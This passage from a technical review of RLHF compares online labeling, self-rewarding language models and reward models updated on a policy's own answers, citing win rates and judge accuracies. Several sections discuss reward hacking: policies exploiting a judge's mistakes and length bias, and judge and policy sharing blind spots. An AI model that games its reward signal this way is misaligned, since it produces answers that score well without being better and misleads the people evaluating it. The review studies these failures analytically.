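The information-directed variant changes which two of the 16 answers the labeler sees. It adds 100 small networks to the reward model, each with different random starting weights, and selects the pair on which their predictions vary most. If half the networks give the first answer a 90% chance of winning and the other half give it 10%, a label would show which half is closer to the truth. If all 100 networks predict 50%, the average is the same as in the first case, but the predictions don't vary, so a label would provide little information. When the prompt asked whether a passage about drinking water was positive or negative, the least informative pair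 was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral".

This variant needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline RLHF with 200,000, which would save about $180,000 at roughly a dollar per label. The periodic and online variants also did much better than offline training, so the improvement did not come only from choosing pairs well.

The labels in these experiments came from a reward model rather than from people. The reward model was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, and trained on real human choices. It assigned each pair a probability and drew the winner at random according to that probability, which made the labels realistically noisy. The same reward model was also used to measure how often the final policy's answers beat those of the original. If it gave higher scores to long or confident answers, a policy that learned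 to write them would have counted as better. The tenfold saving therefore measures how quickly a policy learns to write answers that this particular reward model scores highly.

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels with their method would match a billion labels with offline RLHF. They extrapolated this from curves fitted to their results, and a billion labels is 5,000 times the most data they used for offline RLHF. The fitted formula also has both methods approaching a 100% win rate as labels accumulate, which rules out either one leveling off at a lower rate.

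Real labelers would slow the process down as well. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes about 313 batches. If each batch took an hour to label, training would wait 13 days, even with someone working around the clock. Christiano and colleagues avoided such waits by letting the agent keep training while the labels came in, which meant the judge was slightly outdated.

### Why one study restarts the policy and the other doesn't

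Continuing from the previous policy was the worst choice in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, yet the most efficient methods in Asghari and colleagues' never restarted. The most likely explanation is that Wolf and colleagues' policy moved much further between corrections. They trained for 6,000 steps on every 1,000 labels, with almost no penalty for moving away. Asghari and colleagues updated the policy only twice for every 64 labels, and also penalized rapid change. The steps were not the same size, but the difference is large enough to matter. Wolf and colleagues' policy had a long time to exploit a mistake in the judge before new labels could correct it, and by then the policy had lost much of its variety. New labels came soon enough in Asghari and colleagues' experiments that the policy could still adapt.

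The studies agree where their methods are most similar. Asghari and colleagues' periodic variant, which trains in long rounds, pools the comparisons and restarts the policy, as Wolf and colleagues recommend.

Other differences may have contributed. Asghari and colleagues' reward model was about as large as the policy, while Wolf and colleagues' were less than half the policy's size, and larger reward models are harder to exploit. The affirmative nudge clearly mattered too. Neither study varied round length while holding everything else constant, so the explanation remains an inference. It suggests restarting after long rounds, and continuing only if the updates are small and frequent and something else prevents collapse.

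### Does it help to choose the comparisons?

Online training usually leaves the choice of comparisons to chance. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) calls this passive sampling and describes it as wasteful because it relies only on the randomness of the policy's answers. Choosing pairs deliberately could make each label more useful.

Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, also chose which prompts to send to the labeler. Each reward model in a group picked the best of 20 answers to a prompt, and the prompt went to the labeler only if the picks were split. Otherwise, the group's picks supplied the label. Labels from the group trained the policy but never the reward models, since the researchers expected that training reward models on their own output would gradually degrade them. With the same number of labels, policies with 1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters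 won more often than policies trained with three other online methods. Here too, the labeler was a reward model.

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) report a less encouraging result in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They trained policies of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO and several AI judges, and found that choosing which pairs to label had no consistent advantage over picking them at random. Choosing the pairs also made each cycle of labeling and updating take about 20 times as long. The main benefit of choosing them was protecting a 2-billion-parameter policy from occasional collapses in its general abilities.

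This result conflicts less with that of Asghari and colleagues than it seems to, because the two groups selected data differently. Oh and colleagues selected prompts where the policy was uncertain what to write, then picked the answer pairs with the largest difference in the reward that DPO implies. A large difference means that the policy already strongly favors one answer, so the label will often confirm what it has learned. Asghari and colleagues instead looked for disagreement about which answer would win. Oh and colleagues tested only their own selection method, so their result is little evidence about the alternatives.

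Selecting by disagreement doesn't always work either. Christiano and colleagues used it with three reward models in 2017, and on some tasks it did worse than random selection. The evidence for collecting fresh comparisons is stronger than the evidence for any particular way of choosing them.

### The limit that fresh labels leave

Fresh labels clearly ease staleness. They also ease the shortage of data, both because they add more data and because a comparison of the policy's current answers is more useful than another comparison of its old ones. They help much less with label quality.

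Oh and colleagues' experiments show that fresh labels can still be poor if they repeat a weak judge's errors. AI judges labeled new answers as the policies produced them, so no comparison was out of date. When the judge was a small, weak reward model, it often preferred the trained policy's answers to the original policy's more than 90% of the time, yet the trained policy's average accuracy on standard tests could fall by more than 10 percentage points.

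People make different mistakes from those of a small reward model, but they also make the same mistakes repeatedly. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers often preferred replies with web links that did not work, although checking a link takes seconds. The crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers on only about 63% of comparisons.

Labeling also becomes harder as the policy improves. Bai and colleagues' final reward model predicted crowdworkers' choices 74% of the time for answers from the initial model, 70% for those from best-of-n sampling, and 67% for those from the weekly policies. Llama 2's helpfulness reward model matched human choices on 81% of pairs in which people called one answer significantly better, but only 55% when they saw almost no difference. Close pairs need many more labels, because the number required to distinguish a preference from chance grows roughly with the inverse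 square of its distance from 50%. Detecting a 55% preference takes about 36 times as many labels as detecting an 80% preference.

Retraining can weaken a bias without improving the labels. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) studies comparisons in which the preferred answer often has an unwanted bias that the other lacks, so a reward model learns to favor the bias. In each round, the researchers took the best policy so far, had GPT-4.1 rank its answers to 2,560 new prompts, pooled the data and restarted from the initial model. The bias grew less in later rounds because almost all of the best policy's answers were already biased. Most new pairs therefore had the bias on both sides and did not train the reward model to favor it. GPT-4.1's judgment had not changed, and the later policies also improved less in overall quality.

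Correcting the labels requires changing how people judge answers. Asghari and colleagues expect many answers to become too complex for people to compare unaided, and suggest having an AI system explain why one answer is better so that a person can check its reasoning. This could help when a flaw is hard to find but easy to confirm. It could also make the labels worse if the explanation is persuasive but wrong, since hurried readers in Wen and colleagues' experiments were persuaded by wrong answers.

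## Can a model be its own judge and get better at judging?

Human labels take time to collect, and new labels repeat the labelers' earlier mistakes. A language model that judges its own answers needs no new labels once it has learned the basics of judging. Because the judge and the policy are the same network, every update to the policy also updates the judge.

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) proposed this approach in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They wanted a judge that would improve during training, so that the original human data would no longer limit the policy. Judging an answer is a task that a prompt can describe, so they expected a model that got better at following instructions to get better at judging too.

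A model can learn from its own judgments only if it judges better than it writes. As with human labelers, judging may be easier than writing, because the model sees the finished answer and can compare several alternatives. Even if training on these judgments improves the model's answers, it may not make the model a better judge.

### One round of self-rewarding

Yuan and colleagues started with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which had not been fine-tuned. They trained it on 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people also ranked alternative answers to the same prompt. They also trained it on 1,630 examples of judging, each with a prompt, an answer, a short justification and a score out of 5.

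Open Assistant has human rankings of answers but no scores or justifications, so a model trained on the 3,200 answers generated the scores and justifications. The researchers kept only the judgments that ranked answers in the same order as humans had, and used them as the judge's first training examples. None of the judge's later verdicts had an outside check.

Each round of self-rewarding had five steps:

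1. A separate, fixed model, Llama 2-Chat, wrote new prompts after seeing eight examples.
2. The model in training wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scored each answer three times, and the researchers averaged the scores. The instructions offered one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair, unless their scores were equal.
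5. DPO trained the model to prefer the first answer to the second, which produced the next version.

For example, if the four averages were 4.33, 4, 3.67 and 3, the model would learn to prefer the first answer to the last, and the middle two would go unused.

M0 is the untrained model, and M1 is the model trained on the human data. M1 judged the 3,964 pairs used to train M2, and M2 judged the 6,942 pairs used to train M3. The researchers counted three iterations, but only two involved self-rewarding, since the first trained M1 on the human data.

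The losing answers were essential. Yuan and colleagues also tried training without them, adding 11,254 answers with perfect scores to the ordinary fine-tuning data. The resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the baseline and lost 30%.

### Better answers and slightly better judging

The researchers evaluated the models' answers with AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 everyday prompts. GPT-4 compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo and picks the better one. M1 won 9.94% of its comparisons, M2 15.38% and M3 20.44%.

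The model also got better at judging. M1's scores put two answers in the same order as the human ranking 78.7% of the time, compared with 80.4% for M2 and 81.7% for M3. The self-rewarding rounds included no new examples of judging, so any improvement was a side effect of learning to write better answers.

The human-ranked examples had a much larger effect than self-rewarding. A model trained only on the 3,200 answers agreed with people 65.1% of the time. Adding the 1,630 judging examples raised agreement by 13.6 percentage points, and the two rounds of self-rewarding added another 3.0. The test set had 531 answers, or roughly 500 pairs, which gives each agreement rate a standard error of nearly two points. Other measures mostly rose as well, including the correlation between the model's ranking and the human one, so the judge probably improved a little.

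Without the judging examples, the model often ignored the scoring format or gave almost every answer a 4. This left only 541 usable pairs for the first round. Self-rewarding still improved the answers, but after two rounds this version lost to M3 in 38.7% of comparisons and won 16.8%.

The judge's instructions also mattered more than self-training did. When Yuan and colleagues replaced their point-by-point scoring with a description of five quality levels, agreement fell from 65.1% to 26.6% for the model trained without judging examples.

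### How much of the gain was real?

The average answer length grew from 1,092 characters for M1 to 1,552 for M2 and 2,552 for M3. Automated graders tend to favor long answers, so some of the rise in win rate may have come from length. AlpacaEval later added a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for this statistically.

In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) applied self-rewarding to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model, for three rounds. Its ordinary win rate rose from 16.1% to 28.4%, while its answers grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters. Its length-controlled win rate rose only from 23.5% to 24.0%, so nearly all of the apparent gain came from longer answers.

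The model's math hardly improved in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, accuracy fell from 60.3% for M1 to 57.7% for M3. Scores for math, coding and reasoning on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10, rose only from 3.83 to 4.17. The researchers concluded that their method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows. The weak results may also partly reflect the training prompts, which contained little reasoning.

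Language models did most of the grading. GPT-4's judgments determined the win rates, and Claude 2 compared versions of the model saved every 200 steps to help the researchers decide when to stop training. Training therefore relied partly on outside judgment, although Claude 2 did not label any of the pairs.

Yuan and colleagues ran a small human evaluation to address doubts about automated grading. Three authors compared each pair of answers without knowing which model had written them, and the majority decided the result. On 50 prompts, M3 won 66% of comparisons against the baseline trained only on human-written answers and lost 18%, while M2 won 56% and lost 20%. M1 won only 28% and lost 46%, although GPT-4 had rated it about equal to the baseline.

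That is good evidence that self-rewarding produced answers people preferred, but weak evidence that the second round helped, since M2's and M3's wins differed by five prompts. The people comparing the answers could also see their length, even though the models' names were hidden. Yuan and colleagues called their results preliminary and expected the improvement to level off eventually.

### Training the judging skill itself

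Self-rewarding trains a model on its answers but not on its judgments, so any improvement in its judging is incidental. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds a third role, the meta-judge. The same model writes the answers, scores them and decides which of its judgments is better.

In each round, the model wrote seven answers per prompt and judged each answer 11 times. For each prompt, the researchers chose the answer whose scores varied most, since the judge was least certain about it. The meta-judge then compared the judgments of that answer two at a time, in both orders, and the results were used to give each judgment an Elo rating, the kind used in chess. The highest- and lowest-rated judgments became a DPO pair for training the model to judge. The model also trained on pairs of answers, as in ordinary self-rewarding.

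To keep answers from growing longer, the researchers chose the shortest answer scoring near the top as the winner and the longest scoring near the bottom as the loser. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four rounds of 5,000 prompts, but trained its judging only in the first two. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4%.

Ordinary self-rewarding with a similar length rule reached 35.5%. Answers in that comparison stayed near 2,000 characters, so length can't explain all of the gains from self-rewarding.

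It is less clear that training the judge produced the extra four points. After three rounds, Meta-Rewarding was ahead by only 0.6 points. Most of its final lead appeared in the fourth round, when neither version was being trained on judgments. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of more difficult prompts, Meta-Rewarding finished at 29.1% and the other version at 27.3%, each with a margin of error of about two points.

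The meta-judge also quickly became biased toward judgments with higher scores, preferring them 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Training on its choices raised the average score the judge gave from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, leaving little room to distinguish good answers from better ones. The meta-judge had no evidence beyond what the judge had, so nothing in the procedure could correct this bias.

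### When the model's own labels are noisy

In self-rewarding, the model has to pick a winner even when two answers are equally good. DPO then trains the model to be confident in that choice, and the next version judges with this unjustified confidence. Wang, He and colleagues (2024) tried to limit this overconfidence in *CREAM* by comparing each version's rankings with the previous version's.

Their models had about 7 billion parameters and were poor at judging when prompted, so the researchers used the reward that DPO implies. Both the current and the previous version ranked the same five answers to each prompt. Kendall's tau, a standard measure of how well two rankings agree, is

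$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}, \qquad C = \frac{\tau + 1}{2}.$$

Five answers make ten pairs. If the two versions order eight of them the same way, $\tau$ is 0.6 and the consistency $C$ is 0.8. Wang and colleagues averaged $C$ over all prompts and used it to weight the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{original label}) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{reversed label}).$$

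With $C$ at 0.8, training pushes the model's confidence in the winner toward 80% instead of 100%. If the label is wrong, as in the earlier Bradley-Terry example, this makes the mistake less extreme but does not reverse it.

The researchers ran five self-rewarding rounds with Llama 3 and measured average accuracy on five tests of science, common sense and math. Accuracy started at 80.2%. With plain self-rewarding, it peaked at 81.0% after one round and fell to 68.6% after five. With CREAM, it peaked at 83.7% after three rounds and was still 82.7% after five. This is the longest run among these studies, and it suggests that two or three rounds can be too few to show a collapse.

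It is less certain why CREAM works. It averaged $C$ over all prompts, so the loss softened every label in a round equally, whether or not the label was reliable. In the first round, $C$ was 0.39, which gave the reversed labels more weight than the originals, yet accuracy still rose. Some of the benefit may therefore come from learning less from each label. Measuring consistency did help, however, since CREAM reached 83.4% after two rounds, compared with 81.3% for a fixed value of $C$ chosen by trial.

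Successive versions of the model can also be consistent without being accurate, because each version learns from labels that the previous one supplied and tends to repeat its mistakes. Consistency stayed above 0.8 after the first round, while the model's rankings were correct no more than 70% of the time.

### Making two internal judges agree

Zhou and colleagues looked for disagreement within a single version of the model. A model trained with DPO can judge two answers either by responding to a prompt that asks which is better or by comparing the rewards that DPO implies. When the researchers applied plain self-rewarding to Mistral 7B, the two methods disagreed on about half of all pairs, as often as they would by chance.

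The self-consistent internal rewards method uses both judges at every training step. If one judge is more than 70% confident, the loss pulls the other toward its prediction. The model trains on a pair of answers only when both judges prefer the same answer. To reduce the effects of wording and order, the method averages the prompted judge's verdicts over two prompts and both orders of the answers.

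Agreement can be useful evidence when the judges make different mistakes. Suppose two judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. They would agree on 58% of pairs and be right on about 84% of those. If they always made the same mistakes, they would agree on every pair and still be right only 70% of the time.

Mistral 7B's length-controlled win rate rose from 10.8% to 24.9% over three rounds. With plain self-rewarding, it started at 10.7%, rose to 12.6%, and fell back to its starting level. The prompted judge in plain self-rewarding was right only about half the time on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with trusted labels, so its verdicts provided almost no information.

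Training the judges to agree may eventually make their agreement less useful, because it encourages them to share mistakes. Zhou and colleagues did not see this within three rounds. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, the verdicts both judges agreed on became more accurate each round, while under plain self-rewarding accuracy fell. A longer run would be a better test, because the judges agree more often as training continues.

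### Judging one reasoning step at a time

A single score for a long mathematical solution gives little information about which steps were good, and it is hard to assign. In a test in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o agreed with human evaluation 32% of the time when it scored whole solutions, but 88% of the time when it compared two possible next steps.

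Their method therefore judges each step separately. The model writes six candidates for the next step and compares each with the others. The candidate with the most wins becomes part of the solution and also forms a DPO pair with the candidate with the fewest wins. If all six tie, the search returns to the previous step. The process repeats until the solution is complete.

Zhang and colleagues ran three self-rewarding rounds on math models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. Average accuracy on six tests rose from 51.3% to 55.7% for the smaller model and from 55.9% to 60.6% for the larger one. Self-rewarding with whole-solution scores raised the smaller model's average by about one point and lowered the larger model's by about the same amount.

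These averages are less reliable than they look, because two of the six tests are small competition sets of 30 and 40 problems. About four-fifths of the larger model's gain came from solving eight more of those 70 problems. The smaller model's improvement is somewhat more convincing, because that model also gained 2.7 to 3.8 points on three larger tests.

The model's judging skill came mostly from outside sources. To create the judging examples, the researchers first trained a separate model on PRM800K, a public dataset of labels for individual reasoning steps. They used this model to choose pairs of better and worse steps. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, then wrote a judgment of each pair, and the researchers kept only the judgments that agreed with the first model. The self-rewarding rounds added no further outside labels, but they started with a judge that had already learned from these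 two models.

### When good and bad answers grow alike

DPO learns from the difference between a winning and a losing answer. This difference shrinks as the policy improves, because its worst answers improve too and RLHF tends to make answers less varied. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the gap between winners' and losers' scores, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, shrank by a factor of nine over four rounds of self-rewarding with Llama 3.1 8B.

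The gradient of the DPO loss, which determines how training changes the model, shows why this matters:

$$-\beta\,\bigl(1-\sigma(\hat r)\bigr)\,\bigl[\nabla \log \pi(y_w|x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l|x)\bigr].$$

Here $\hat r$ is the difference between the two answers' implied rewards, so the factor $1-\sigma(\hat r)$ shrinks as the model learns to separate them. The bracket is the change that would make the winner more likely, minus the change that would make the loser more likely. If the answers are nearly identical, these changes almost cancel and the model learns little. Wang and colleagues prove that the bracket goes to zero as the model's internal representations of the two answers converge.

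Close pairs are also harder to judge, so the remaining signal is both weaker and more often wrong. Some narrowing of the gap between answers is still a sign of success, because it comes partly from the policy no longer writing bad answers.

Wang and colleagues restored the contrast by using answers from earlier and later versions of the model. In each round, the current and original models each wrote seven answers, and the current model scored them all. The current model's best answer became the winner, and the worst answer from either model became the loser. Training on these pairs produced a temporary "future" model. If the future model wrote a better answer, according to the current model's scores, that answer replaced the winner. The researchers then discarded the future model and trained the current one on the improved pairs.

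The comparison was between two rounds of this method and four of ordinary self-rewarding, because each round of the new method required two training runs. The new method's AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 29.4%, compared with 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding, and its length-controlled win rate was 27.9%, compared with 19.9%. Most of the gain came from the old losing answers, since a version without the future model reached 29.1% in four rounds. The benefit was much smaller with a 70-billion-parameter model, where the rates were 33.7% and 32.9%.

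When the model's own judge is unreliable, comparing new answers with old ones may be more useful because the comparison is easier and the label is more likely to be right. The evidence that a reward model learns more from comparing the latest policy's answers applies to labels from humans or a gold model, which can resolve close comparisons that the model's own judge would get wrong. But a large contrast between answers also strengthens the judge's biases. If the judge favors long answers, pairing long new answers with short old ones will reinforce that preference.

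### Did the judges get better?

All of these methods improved the policy's answers, but there is less evidence that they improved its judging. Three of the studies report judging accuracy before training on judging examples, after that training, and again after self-training.

| Experiment | Standard for judging | Before judging examples | After judging examples | After self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
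| Yuan and colleagues, 70B | Human rankings | 65.1% | 78.7% | 81.7% |
| Meta-Rewarding, 8B | Human rankings | 62.8% | 63.2% | 63.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 7B | Labels from other models | 57.2% | 92.8% | 92.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 72B | Labels from other models | 73.4% | 95.6% | 95.6% |

Only Yuan and colleagues' judge ended noticeably above the level it had reached before self-training. Zhang and colleagues' judges had little room to improve. Their test pairs came from the same process as their training examples, so the 92.8% score measures how well the judge copied the other models. The judge could be less accurate about which steps were actually better.

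The Meta-Rewarding result is the most surprising, because the method trains judging directly. The judge's agreement with people fell to 57.7% after the first round, rose to 66.6% after the second, and then fell back almost to its starting level. The researchers suggest that the judge had adapted to the model's own answers, but this test used answers written by people.

A second test, using answers from the original Llama 3 model, only partly supports that explanation. Each judge picked the best and worst of seven answers, and GPT-4 decided whether it agreed. After four rounds, agreement was 64.5% for Meta-Rewarding and 64.4% for self-rewarding without any training on judgments. On another 170 pairs that GPT-4 had labeled in advance, agreement was 57.4% for Meta-Rewarding and 53.0% for self-rewarding, but with so few pairs the difference could easily be chance.

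A policy can keep improving even when its judge doesn't, because a fixed ability to recognize good answers can still guide it toward writing them more often. Better answers from a self-rewarding model therefore don't by themselves show that its judging has improved. Yuan and colleagues hoped for a cycle in which better answers lead to better judging, which leads to still better answers, but most of these experiments show only that the answers improve.

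### Self-judging compared with an outside judge

Comparisons with a separate reward model trained in advance can test whether self-judging has an advantage of its own, but the results are mixed. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, Mistral 7B reached a length-controlled win rate of 24.9% when trained with self-consistent internal rewards and 15.9% when trained with an outside reward model of 8 billion parameters. However, only the internal-reward method included corrections for length and inconsistent labels, so the difference may not be due to the choice of judge alone.

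Meta-Rewarding also did better than an outside judge in its first round, with 27.9% compared with 24.6%, even though the outside judge was a much larger reward model, at 34 billion parameters. The researchers suspected that the outside judge favored long answers.

Wang, Wang and colleagues changed only the judge. An outside judge with 6 billion parameters gave about the same results as self-judging, and a 13-billion-parameter judge from the same family gave clearly better ones. This held for both ordinary and Temporal Self-Rewarding, which suggests that the quality of the judgments mattered more than whether they came from the policy.

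The CREAM experiments also tested an outside reward model with access to the correct answers for the test tasks' training questions. Llama 2, the weaker model, needed this outside information far more than Llama 3 did. After two rounds, Llama 2 reached an average accuracy of 59.4% with the outside judge, 50.5% with CREAM and 40.1% with plain self-rewarding. Llama 3 did slightly better with CREAM (83.4%) than with the outside judge (82.1%).

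The latest of these experiments is from August 2025, and all of them used models that are now well behind the best available. A current model would probably make fewer random mistakes as its own judge, so methods that mainly reduce noise may help less. The remaining mistakes could be harder to find, because something false the model has learned can lead it both to write a wrong answer and to approve it, however many times it repeats the judgment.

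## Can a reward model learn from the policy's answers without new human labels?

Developers can also keep the reward model separate from the policy and update it on the policy's latest answers without collecting new human comparisons. This keeps the training data current, but the new answers have no labels, so developers need another way to determine which ones are better. If they use the reward model's own scores, training may only make the model more confident in its existing mistakes, as in the earlier Bradley-Terry example.

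### Training on confident predictions

*Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2025), first released in 2024, was an early test of self-labeling that used answers from existing datasets rather than the policy's own. The researchers trained reward models on 15% of the human labels in each dataset and hid the rest. The reward model then estimated the probability that each remaining answer was good. If it gave one answer in a pair a probability above 55% and the other below 45%, the researchers treated the first as the winner and trained the model on the pair. When too few pairs met this rule, they used pairs whose probabilities differed by at least 30 percentage points, so that the model also learned to separate two good answers or two bad ones.

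Across four datasets and three base models, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points, to within an average of 0.3 points of reward models trained on all the human labels. The gains were probably this large because some of the starting models were only a little better than chance. The underlying language models already contained a good deal of information about what makes an answer good, and the confident labels were right often enough for the reward models to learn to use it. Most of the improvement came in the first round. The second round helped least and sometimes lowered accuracy.

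Huang and colleagues argue that this kind of training works when the reward model starts with more than 50% accuracy. But average accuracy can hide a bias. A reward model that is right on 70% of all pairs may be right on only 30% of the pairs where the wrong answer is long and the correct one is short. Training on its own confident labels for those pairs would teach it to favor length even more.

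### SAVE

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, applied self-labeling to the policy's own answers. Their method, SAVE, appeared in May 2026 and updates the reward model and the policy in the same run. It starts with an existing 3-billion-parameter reward model and adds a second output, which reads only the prompt and predicts the average score of the policy's answers to it. Each training step then has six parts:

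1. The policy writes 16 answers to each of 32 prompts.
2. The reward model scores every answer, and SAVE subtracts the learned average for that prompt.
3. SAVE drops answers whose scores are too close to the average. It also skips a prompt if all the remaining answers are on the same side of the average.
4. Training pushes the scores of answers above the average up and the scores of those below it down.
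5. The learned average moves toward the mean of the group's new scores.
6. The updated reward model rescores the same answers, and the policy learns from the new scores.

Suppose the learned average is 5 and four answers score 7.2, 6.5, 5.4 and 3.1. Early in training, SAVE drops the third answer because it is only 0.4 from the average. The cutoff starts at about 1.1 and falls to zero halfway through the run, after which every answer counts. With $r(y)$ as an answer's score, $v$ as the learned average, and $Y^+$ and $Y^-$ as the answers above and below it, the reward model's loss is

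$$-\frac{1}{|Y^+|}\sum_{y\in Y^+}\log\frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{v}+\sum_{y'\in Y^+}e^{r(y')}}\;-\;\log\frac{e^{v}}{e^{v}+\sum_{y\in Y^-}e^{r(y)}}.$$

The loss falls as the two groups' scores move away from $v$ in opposite directions. It also pulls together the scores of the above-average answers, so SAVE does not force a ranking among answers it treats as good.

The policy supplies the answers, but all the labels come from the reward model's own scores, so much depends on which score divides good answers from bad. Wang and colleagues give the example of a passage about early color film. The policy named the topic as "Color cinematography" in one answer and "Color motion-picture photography" in another. Both were correct, and they scored 7.469 and 7.719. A simpler method that always pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring answers would train the reward model to prefer the second for no good reason.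 SAVE uses a learned average as the dividing line, which was 5.375 in this case, so both answers were above it.

The example works only because the learned average was about two points below the policy's actual scores. The group's true average would have fallen between the two answers. When the researchers used the true average instead of the learned one, the reward model's accuracy dropped from 76.0% to about 69%. A learned average may help because it reflects how answers to similar prompts usually score, so a whole group of good answers can fall on the same side of it.

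### What SAVE improved

With Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter policy, SAVE raised the reward model's average accuracy across six reward model benchmarks from 76.0% to 76.5%, 76.8% or 77.3%, depending on the reinforcement learning algorithm. With a smaller policy, accuracy reached 76.4% to 76.7%. Further training on existing preference data alone gave 76.4%, so using the policy's answers added between 0 and 0.9 percentage points.

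The effect on the policy was larger.

| Qwen3-4B policy | Reward model used | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 50.0% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary training | Original, frozen | 51.7% | 30.2% |
| Trained together with the reward model | Updated by SAVE | 53.3% | 33.5% |
| New policy trained afterward | Improved by SAVE, then frozen | 54.2% | 33.9% |

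The policy scored 30.2% on Arena-Hard when trained with a frozen reward model from before SAVE, and 33.9% with a frozen one from after. Training with the earlier model had made the policy slightly worse, so the gain over the starting policy was 2.0 points. The best policy came from freezing the improved reward model. This suggests that a better judge produced the gain, and that the judge didn't need to keep changing while the policy trained. GPT-4.1 mini graded both benchmarks, and the researchers acknowledge that human evaluation would be stronger evidence.

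### Can the policy expose mistakes that the reward model then corrects?

SAVE's reward model learns from its own rankings, which is the obvious objection to the method. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) make the general point in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that a judge and a policy adapting to each other often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them.

Wang, Wu and colleagues answer with a minimax argument, in which the reward model minimizes a quantity that the policy maximizes. The quantity is the reward model's loss minus a KL penalty on the policy. The reward model is trained directly to lower the loss. The policy is trained only to get high scores, but the researchers prove that, under certain conditions, this also raises the loss. Ordinary policy training would then keep producing difficult answers that the reward model could learn from.

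The proof treats each score as the answer's true quality plus an error. It assumes that a policy update increases the average squared error on the policy's answers, that the reward model's loss rises at least in proportion to this error, and that the KL penalty doesn't cancel the rise. The error plausibly increases once overoptimization has begun, and developers can keep the KL penalty small, but the assumption about the loss is much harder to defend.

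Suppose the learned average is 5, a persuasive wrong answer scores 8 and a correct answer scores 4. The loss is 0.36, and it would be the same if the first answer really were better, because the formula doesn't include true quality. If training moves the scores to 9 and 3, the loss falls to 0.15 even though the scores are now further from the truth. The loss rises when the policy's answers score close to the average, so the assumption is reasonable for mistakes the reward model is uncertain about. It fails for confident mistakes, which are the ones that reward hacking exploits.

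Even when the assumptions hold, the proof shows only that the policy finds answers with a high loss. It doesn't show that lowering the loss makes the scores more accurate, because the reward model still determines whether each answer belongs above or below the average.

The researchers cite a test in which they froze the policy and continued to update the reward model. The reward model's accuracy reached 76.5%, compared with 77.3% when the policy was also updated. This is some evidence that a changing policy provides more useful answers, though the reward model gained 0.5 points even with the policy frozen. The test doesn't show that SAVE corrected confident mistakes.

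### Giving the reward model the policy's hidden states

Another approach gives the reward model the policy's hidden states as a new input. These are the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) built a method called R2M that does this, described in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*. They first found that two answers with the same preference label tended to have more similar hidden states than two with different labels, especially in the network's deeper layers, so the hidden states contain some information about quality.

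R2M passes the policy's final-layer hidden states through a small trainable module and blends the result with the reward model's representation of the answer. At first the blend consists entirely of the reward model's representation, and the policy's share grows during training. After each policy update, R2M trains only this module and the layer that produces the score, so the update takes little compute.

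R2M still takes its labels from the reward model. It treats the highest-scoring answer in each group as the winner and the lowest-scoring as the loser, the same pairing that brought almost no improvement in SAVE's experiments. It also adds a term that encourages some answers to stand out from the rest. This term first rescales the scores to a common spread, so a group whose gaps are all tiny counts as much as one with large gaps. Random differences cancel out over many groups, Huang and colleagues argue, but differences caused by a consistent bias would not.

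The reward model had an accuracy of 72.3% on UltraFeedback, a public dataset with labels from AI models. Adding the untrained module lowered accuracy to 68.3% with one policy and 69.2% with another. After training, accuracy rose to 77.4% and 78.6%, respectively.

Comparisons with simpler methods suggest that much of the improvement came from the hidden states and that self-labeling was unreliable without them. With Llama 3 8B as the policy, the length-controlled win rate was 28.4% with a frozen reward model, 31.0% when the researchers updated only the scoring layer, without the hidden states, and 34.5% with R2M. Replacing the hidden states with random noise gave 25.4%. On a summarization task, updating only the scoring layer lowered the win rate from 75.3% to 66.9%, while R2M raised it to 81.6%.

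This can be seen as giving the reward model a second network's reading of the same text, which can correct some mistakes if the two networks make different ones. But the score then no longer depends on the text alone, so two policies could write the same answer and receive different rewards.

### Searching for answers that the reward model gets wrong

A label can correct the reward model only if it sometimes conflicts with the model's score. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) describes REFORM, a method that creates such labels by controlling which policy writes an answer.

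REFORM searches for good answers that the reward model scores too low by using a policy trained on human preferences, which should mostly write good answers. At each word or part of a word, it considers only the most likely continuations under this policy and favors the one that most reduces the reward model's score. It searches for bad answers that score too high by using a policy trained on the same preferences with the labels reversed and favoring continuations that raise the score.

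REFORM compares each new answer with one from the original human-labeled pair. If a supposedly good answer scores below the original losing answer, or a supposedly bad one scores above the original winner, REFORM adds the corrected pair to the training data. The researchers did this for the 5% of pairs that the reward model predicted best, because earlier work suggested that these had the most influence on training. They then trained a new reward model on the old and new pairs.

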